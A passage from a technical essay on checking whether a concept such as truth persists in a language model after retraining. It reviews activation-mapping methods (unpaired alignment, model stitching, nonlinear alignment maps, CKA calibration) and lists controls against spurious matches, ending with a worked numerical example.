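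The harm a mirrored map does to a concept check depends on the concept. A probe for smiling would still work, because a smiling face is still smiling when mirrored, but a probe for whether someone is looking left would give the opposite label. A probe carried by A∘S keeps its accuracy if S does not change the concept's label, but in the example on the line, S changes every label.

### Lung cells and coarse concepts

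The other real-data experiment comes closer to retraining on different data. Syrota and colleagues trained models of gene activity on separate sets of lung cells, then aligned them using a sample of 3,000 cells for each model, with no cells shared between the samples. When tested on 10,000 further cells, the map matched up to 38% to their exact partners, compared with one in ten thousand expected by guessing. The nearest cell was of the right type about 90% of the time.

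Much of the gap between 38% and perfect accuracy comes from the models rather than the missing pairs. Even a map fitted on the true pairs reached only 36% to 69% accuracy across the settings tested, and the unpaired method achieved 59% to 72% of that accuracy. But the training sets were less different than "separate" suggests, because Syrota and colleagues randomly split cells from the same four donors.

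A map can thus preserve a coarse concept such as cell type even if it gets most individual matches wrong. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), which aligns different kinds of data such as images and text without pairs, likewise claims only a coarse alignment. For language models, the topic of a text is probably a coarse concept, but truth is not, because "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in Poland" differ in truth but share almost everything else. A map that preserves topics could easily confuse these two sentences, so preserving topics is only weak evidence that it maps truth correctly.

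### Ruling out a symmetry

Known pairs are the most direct remedy. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) describes known correspondences as breaking the symmetry between incompatible coordinate systems. In the example on the line, one true statement that both networks have processed is enough, since the correct map sends it to +1 and the flipped map sends it to −1. Real pairs are noisier, but if each independently favours the correct map with a probability of 80%, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Without pairs, reaching the same 94% at weights of 0.52 and 0.48 took about 2,400 statements from each network.

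The pairs have to be inputs that the symmetry moves. A perfectly symmetrical face cannot reveal a mirrored map, and a pair of statements about sport may not reveal a map that confuses true and false statements about cities. Ruling out every distance-preserving alternative takes more pairs. According to Syrota and colleagues, the number needed is one more than the number of dimensions of M, and the pairs must be close together and in general position. A few pairs can also improve the fit itself. Narayanaswamy and colleagues matched English and French words by combining very few known translations with the shape of the two clouds, and their method found more correct matches than the others they tried.

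If no pairs remain, the tester can use a few labelled statements to choose between a map and its flipped version. The tester then has to measure the AUROC on other statements.

Repeating the fit helps only if the runs do not reach the same wrong solution. On the faces, 20% of the runs failed, and all the failures were mirror images. If two runs fail independently at this rate, they agree on the correct map 64% of the time and on the mirrored one 4% of the time, so about 6% of agreeing pairs are wrong. With an exact symmetry, each run is as likely to be wrong as right, and runs that agree are wrong half the time, however many there are. Runs on the same samples can also share an accidental imbalance in those samples, so it is better to repeat the fit on separate parts of the data.

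Disagreement between maps is more informative. If two different maps M₁ and M₂ fit equally well, the tester can apply M₁ to an old activation, then apply the inverse of M₂ to the result. Comparing the probe's score before and after shows whether the disagreement affects the concept. The tester can also look for near-symmetries before retraining, by randomly splitting the old network's activations into two halves and fitting a map between them from many starting points. The correct map here is the identity, so any other map that fits about as well reveals a near-symmetry that could mislead the later comparison.

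### How far the result reaches

The uniqueness theorem is separate from the matching guarantees. Syrota and colleagues prove that the best possible coupling approaches the correct one as the samples grow, but their solver may stop at a worse solution, and they do not know how many samples a given accuracy requires. Their method also requires the vectors in both networks to have the same number of entries, which is true after an ordinary fine-tune but not after a switch to a model of a different width.

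They did not test language models. Their image networks used vectors of 16 or 32 entries, and their cell models used 20, while the activations of a current language model have thousands. Even at that size, computing the distances takes about 810 GPU-hours per network for 15,000 face photographs, and the compute needed grows with the square of the number of inputs.

Text also lacks an obvious distance to pull back. An autoencoder turns its vectors back into pictures, so the tester can measure how much the picture changes when a vector changes. A language model turns its activations into predictions of the next token. The tester could measure changes in these predictions, much as Syrota and colleagues did with a cell's predicted gene activity. But retraining usually changes the predictions, so the distances would differ between the old and new networks.

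The assumptions can still hold when a model is retrained on different data, if both networks represent the same inputs and the tester samples those inputs in the same way. If the mix of sampled texts changes, even the correct map will not reproduce the new network's cloud of points.

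## Matches created by the map, and the controls that expose them

A few known pairs can rule out a mirrored map, and after most retrainings the tester has thousands of them. But even a map fitted on correct pairs can make a concept look shared when only one network has it. Maps tend to err this way, whereas crosscoders can make a shared concept look new, as described earlier. The risk depends on what the map is trained to do and how flexible it is. Some similarity scores are also high for networks that have nothing in common.

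### Maps trained to give the right answer

Model stitching joins the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. A map between them, the stitch, is trained while the weights of both networks stay fixed. When the combined network performs about as well as the receiver alone, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent the data similarly.

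Let f(x) be the sender's activation at the join, g(x) the receiver's own activation there, and r the receiver's remaining layers. Task training chooses the stitch T that minimises the average of

L(r(T(f(x))), y)

where y is the correct answer and L measures the error. Direct matching instead minimises the average distance

‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖

Procrustes and ridge regression, described earlier, are forms of direct matching that use squared distances.

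The formula for task training does not contain g(x), so T can produce any activation from which the receiver's later layers give the right answer. In an invented example, the receiver answers TRUE if the two entries of its activation have a positive sum, and the sender detects only whether a statement mentions Poland. If all the false training statements mention Poland and none of the true ones do, task training can find a map that sends statements about Poland to (−9, −9) and all others to (9, 9). The combined network then answers correctly for every training statement, even though the sender does not detect truth and the receiver may never compute such activations itself.

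Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) reported a sign of this problem in *Model Stitching*. They trained 16 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and, for all 256 ordered pairs of networks, stitched every block of layers in the sender to every block in the receiver. Each layer of the sender fitted all layers at the same relative depth or earlier in the receiver, although they had expected it to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Stitches to or from untrained networks mostly failed, so the stitches could not solve the task alone.

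Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the stitches were "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic activations. To test this, they trained other stitches by direct matching and compared how far each kind of stitch's outputs were from the receiver's own activations. The task-trained stitches' outputs were usually farther away, but by less than the researchers had predicted, so they left the question open.

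Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and ran two sanity checks. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same position. The table gives the share of layers that each method matched to the expected layer. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between inputs in one network with those in the other, without using a stitch.

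| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task training | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task training, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from those produced by unrelated images. In most cases, the detectors separated the task-trained stitches' outputs from normal activations almost perfectly. This was true even of some stitches that joined a layer to itself, although their training started from a map that left the activations unchanged. When direct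 matching gave good accuracy, the detectors classified its outputs as normal.

These results favour fitting the map to activations and using behaviour only to test it. However, they come from image classifiers, and none of the methods reliably identified matching layers between transformers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls direct matching too "penalizing", because it ignores which parts of the activation the later layers use. The paper proposes a compromise, in which the stitched network has to reproduce the receiver's activations in every layer from the join to the second-to-last layer.

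### Stitching noise into a working network

A stitched network can perform well even if the sender contains none of the information that the receiver normally uses. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) demonstrated this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to name the colour of patches that contained no digits, and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then trained a stitch from the colour network to the digit network so that each colour would be classified as a different digit. The combined network was 100% accurate on this task, while the digit network alone was 99% accurate on digits.

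They also left out the sender. For each of the ten digits, they drew one random vector and made 6,000 noisy copies of it to replace a sender's activations. These copies could be stitched into a digit network just as well. When they stitched noise into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was only 4% to 5% at the two earliest joins, but 97% at the third and 100% at the three later ones. The ImageNet network scores 76% on photographs.

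Smith and colleagues argue that the stitch only needs well-separated clusters. If ten cluster centres point in linearly independent directions, a linear map can send them to any ten points, so the stitch can assign each cluster to any class. When they spread the noise more widely and the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

Another experiment stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially when the stitch was in the later layers. The stitch had matched the activations of each digit with those of a different digit, and this could not be detected from the accuracy.

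Stitching sometimes failed. A network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures reached at most 49% when stitched into the standard ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues point out that such a failure may only mean that training did not find a good stitch. Balogh and Jelasity are more confident that a failed task-trained stitch is evidence of dissimilarity. That inference is safer if the same training procedure succeeds on a pair of networks known to match.

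*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes Smith and colleagues' results to the fact that standard stitching ignores invariances, which are changes to an input that leave a network's activations the same. For example, the colour network gives nearly the same activation to two red patches of different brightness, while the digit network may respond to that change and ignore others. A persistence check can apply this idea by changing one word to make a statement false and checking that the carried probe's score also changes.

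### Exchanging only part of an activation

A stitch replaces the receiver's whole activation, which gives it a lot of freedom. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) reduces this freedom by exchanging only part of the activation. It learns one rotation for each network, which gathers the information that affects behaviour into a few entries, then copies those entries from one network's activation into the other's and leaves the rest in place. If the match is real, the receiving network should behave as though it had processed the other network's input. Grant trains and tests the exchange in both directions, and also between two inputs to the same network.

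The main test used small recurrent networks that read up to 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions to transfer this behaviour between two such networks. An ordinary stitch transferred it almost perfectly with a map that had only two independent output directions.

Grant gives two reasons for the difference. A stitch only has to produce one workable activation for each possible answer, while the exchanged entries have to work alongside everything else in the activation. A stitch can also draw on information that the sender's later layers ignore. In a persistence check, this could make a network appear to use the concept of truth when the network only carries information about truth.

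Grant also compared toxic and nontoxic fine-tunes of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Behaviour transferred better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one. For the nontoxic models, the difference was not significant. The exchanged entries may also contain information irrelevant to behaviour, so this method needs controls too.

### When the map works out the concept itself

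A flexible enough map can still create a match when it is fitted to activations instead of answers. In the invented example below, the new network stores only the city and country a statement names, while the old network also stores whether the statement is true.

| Statement | City entry | Country entry | Truth in the old network | Affine prediction of truth | City × country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
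| Tokyo is in Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Warsaw is in Poland | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in Poland | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Warsaw is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Neither entry alone correlates with truth, so the best affine map predicts 0 for all four statements, and the old probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A nonlinear map can multiply the two entries and predict truth perfectly. The map has learned which city is in which country from the old network's activations, without truth labels, and the new network does not represent this information.

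A map that has learned geography this way should fail on cities that don't appear in the fitting text. The fitting text therefore has to exclude the cities in the test statements, not just the statements themselves.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Suppose a sentence names two people and then says that one gives something to the other, and the network has to name the recipient. One possible algorithm first works out whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. The experimenter looks for the part of the activation that holds the giver's position and copies it from one sentence's activation into another's. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should match the one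 the algorithm gives with the copied position. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that give the predicted answer.

To find the right part of the activation, the experimenter trains an invertible alignment map that rearranges the activation so that a few entries hold the value. Sutter and colleagues prove that if this map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

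1. The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
4. The algorithm's steps can be assigned to the network's layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition means that the activation identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. By the third condition, every answer the algorithm requires has an activation that produces it. So a perfect match would exist even if the network solved the task in a completely different way.

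The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia language models and tested them on sentences not used to train the maps. The 410-million-parameter model begins to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached almost perfect accuracy at every stage, including before the model had been trained. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model.

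Nonlinear maps also gave perfect results on the untrained versions of two smaller Pythia models, which cannot solve the task even after training. On a different task, a small untrained network reached over 80%. So a high score with a flexible map is no evidence that the network has learned anything.

These maps were trained on the network's answers, like a task-trained stitch, so the results do not carry over directly to maps fitted on neutral text. But the table above shows that those maps can also create false matches when they are too flexible.

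### The case for flexible maps

Restricting the map to rotations or affine functions can hide a real correspondence. For example, one network might store an angle θ directly while another stores its cosine and sine. Over less than a full turn, each form determines the other, but no affine map turns θ into its cosine and sine. Syrota and colleagues' clothing pictures are a real example, since a nonlinear map matched most of them but a rotation matched very few.

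Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found concepts encoded nonlinearly in real networks. They call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where a complex probe might memorise the answers instead of reading them from the network.

In their results, increasingly simple maps became sufficient as training progressed. The tester can therefore try a series of maps of increasing flexibility and run each on an untrained network as a control. A rotation that works on the retrained network but not on the untrained one is informative. A nonlinear map can also provide evidence if it does clearly better on the retrained network than on the untrained one, when tested on names and facts that were not in the fitting text, but it is uninformative if it works equally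 well on both.

### Similarity that comes from width and selection

Testers sometimes compare whole representations with a similarity score instead of fitting a map, but these scores can be high for unrelated networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies the width of the activations and the choice of layers as two causes.

For the effect of width, let X be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of the d entries in an activation, with every column centred on zero. Let X′ be the same table for the other network. The linear version of CKA is

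‖XᵀX′‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖X′ᵀX′‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the networks are unrelated, each entry of XᵀX′ averages zero. Its square does not, however, and the formula adds up d² of these squares. If all entries vary independently and by the same amount, CKA comes to about d/(n + d). For activations with 4,096 entries and 1,024 inputs, two completely unrelated networks would score about 0.8. With 100,000 inputs, they would score about 0.04. Real activations vary mainly in fewer directions, which makes the effect smaller.

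This problem is much smaller for scores that compare nearest neighbours. For each input, the mutual nearest-neighbour score finds the k closest other inputs in each network and measures the fraction that the two sets share. For unrelated networks of any width, the score averages k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. This is about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

The choice of layers matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs of layers. If every pair had a 1% chance of passing a threshold by accident, and the pairs were independent, at least one would almost certainly pass. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so there are fewer independent chances, but deeper networks still tend to get higher maximum scores.

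Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by shuffling the inputs:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one network, so that each activation has the wrong partner, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Put the real score and the K shuffled ones in order, and take the value at position ⌈(1 − α)(K + 1)⌉ from the bottom as the threshold τ, where α is usually 0.05 and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
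4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real score and 1 is the highest possible score, or 0 if s is below τ.

In an invented example, the real score is 0.85 and there are 199 shuffles. The threshold is the 190th of the 200 values. If that value is 0.81, the calibrated score is 0.04/0.19, or about 0.21.

If the tester reports the highest score over many pairs of layers, then for each shuffle they have to apply the same new order to all layers and take the highest score again. Gröger and colleagues showed on random data that correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result. The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as statements written from the same template, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

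### How much networks converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even between image and text networks. If they all converged on one geometry, a map between two capable networks would probably reflect real shared structure.

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 images with matching text and 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the mutual nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but they find little evidence that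 the overall geometry converges. The networks did not agree on distances, even between close neighbours.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They therefore designed a global score that also ignores exact distances. For each network, they connect all the inputs using the set of links with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree. They then count the links that the two networks' trees share.

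This score was also above chance for all 204 pairs after calibration, and it generally rose with the models' capability. Its ranking of the pairs closely matched that of the nearest-neighbour score (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that networks share global relationships as well as local ones.

But the two scores partly measure the same thing. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of the tree's links. The high correlation is therefore weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems.

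The result on distances is clearer. You et al. weighted each shared link by how closely the two networks agreed on its length, after adjusting for overall scale. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference reduces a link's weight to 39%, the nearest-neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score kept 35%. At a setting ten times as strict, both kept about 6%. Stricter settings necessarily lower the scores, so the more important finding is that their rise with capability also weakened. Both studies found that networks converge more on which inputs are related than on how far apart they are.

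A rotation preserves every distance, so these results give little reason to expect that a rotation could closely match an image model's representations to a language model's. The results do not cover a model and its own fine-tune, which start with the same geometry. Agreement on neighbours also does not show that the concept of truth has persisted, because statements that differ only in whether they are true are probably close neighbours anyway.

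### The controls, step by step

Each control removes one possible source of a real match and repeats the check. The remaining score shows how much of the original result something other than that source can explain.

1. Fit the map on text that does not contain the concept or any names from the test statements. If the old probe works only after the tester adds such text, the map may have learned the concept during fitting.

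2. Try maps in order of flexibility, starting with the identity map (the frozen probe), followed by a rotation, an affine map and a nonlinear map. If only the most flexible map works, it may have computed the concept itself. The next control tests this.

3. Replace the retrained network with an untrained one of the same design, fit each map again and score the carried probe. A high score exposes surface features of the text or an overly flexible map. Several sets of random weights show how much the control varies. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests the same control for stitching, as a measure of "unwanted learning".

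4. Shuffle the pairs before fitting the map, as Duan did. The carried probe's AUROC should average about 0.5, but single runs can be far above or below it if truth is one of the main ways in which the activations vary. The real score should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. If the tester chose the best of several layers, the same choice has to be made for each shuffle, which exposes scores that come from selection.

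5. Carry random directions through the correctly fitted map. If many of them separate true from false statements about as well as the old probe does, the test is too easy, and the result says little about that probe's direction. The steering test needs random directions too, as described earlier.

6. Train the refitted probe on meaningless labels. Sutter and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang (2019) for this idea, called a control task, as a way to control for how much a probe can memorise. Shuffling the labels of individual statements is not enough, because even a probe that memorises will then score about 0.5 on new statements. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For statements about cities, the tester can give each city a random label and test on other statements about the same cities. A high score shows that the probe can learn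 cities one by one, so it may have done the same with the real labels.

7. Test a concept that the new network is known to lack. The tester can fine-tune a copy of the old network on invented facts, such as which made-up towns belong to which made-up countries, and train a probe to separate true from false statements about them. The new network has never encountered these facts, so a carried probe should score about 0.5. A higher score means that the check can report persistence where there is none.

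As a last control, deleting the concept's directions from the new network's activations, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, is useful for testing a nonlinear map but cannot test an affine one. After an affine map, the carried probe is still a linear probe on the new activations, so it has to fail once no linear probe can read the concept.

### Working one check through to a verdict

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has fine-tuned a model and wants to know whether the concept of truth persists. A probe trained with labels on the new network has an AUROC of 0.90. The old probe, carried over with an affine map that the developer fitted on neutral text, scores 0.82. Compared with chance, the carried probe keeps

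(0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 80%

of the new probe's performance. By Sadeghi and Becker's criterion, this would just count as strong.

The developer then repeats the procedure with an untrained network, and the carried probe scores 0.70. This network has learned nothing about truth, so 0.70 is a better starting point than 0.50. Above that control, the carried probe keeps

(0.82 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 60%

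Measured by d′, the shares are 71% above chance and 52% above the control.

The wording of the test statements can explain the 0.70. Suppose that 70% of the true statements but only 30% of the false ones name a European country, and that a statement scores 1 if it names one and 0 otherwise. A random true statement then scores above a random false one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the two tie with probability 0.42. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

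An untrained network can supply this information. It gives each token a random vector, and its attention layers mix the vectors of earlier tokens into the activation at the closing punctuation mark. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a linear map can recover fairly well which words occurred. The old network's activations also depend on the words, so the map learns to relate the two networks' activations. If the old probe was trained on statements with the same imbalance, it responds partly to country names, and the mapped activations contain information about those names.

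Subtracting the control corrects for this only roughly, because the effects of wording and truth on AUROC are not additive. It is better to remove the cue by balancing the words, as in the Tokyo and Warsaw statements. Suppose that on such a set the new network's own probe scores 0.86, the carried probe 0.76 and the control 0.52. The carried probe then beats the control by 0.24, which is 71% of the new probe's margin of 0.34. The control may stay above 0.50 even with balanced words, because the random layers of an untrained network are nonlinear and can make some combinations of words linearly readable.

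The developer also tries the other maps on the original statements.

| Map | Carried probe, retrained network | Carried probe, untrained network | Difference | Share kept above the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (frozen probe) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 13% |
| Rotation | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 61% |
| Affine | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 75% |

The nonlinear map has the highest score and the highest share, but it is the least convincing of the three fitted maps. Its control scores so close to the new network's own probe that its share is a ratio of two tiny differences. The rotation beats its control by the largest margin, so it gives the best evidence that the match is real.

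These differences are also subject to sampling error. With 150 true and 150 false statements, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of about 0.024 for the affine map's 0.82 and 0.030 for its control. If the two errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.12 is about 0.04 to 0.20. A paired bootstrap would usually give a narrower interval. The interval of 0.04 to 0.20 excludes zero, but it is too wide to establish that the true share is close to 60%.

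The evidence for the three claims of persistence varies in strength. The new network's own probe supports the claim that the network carries the information, if a probe trained with labels on the untrained network scores well below 0.90. The frozen probe's score of 0.55 barely supports the strict version of correspondence, in which the concept keeps its direction in the same coordinates. The rotation and the affine map only partly support the looser version, because about 40% of the range above the control did not carry over. None of these scores measures whether the new network uses the concept, so the developer still needs a steering or removal experiment.
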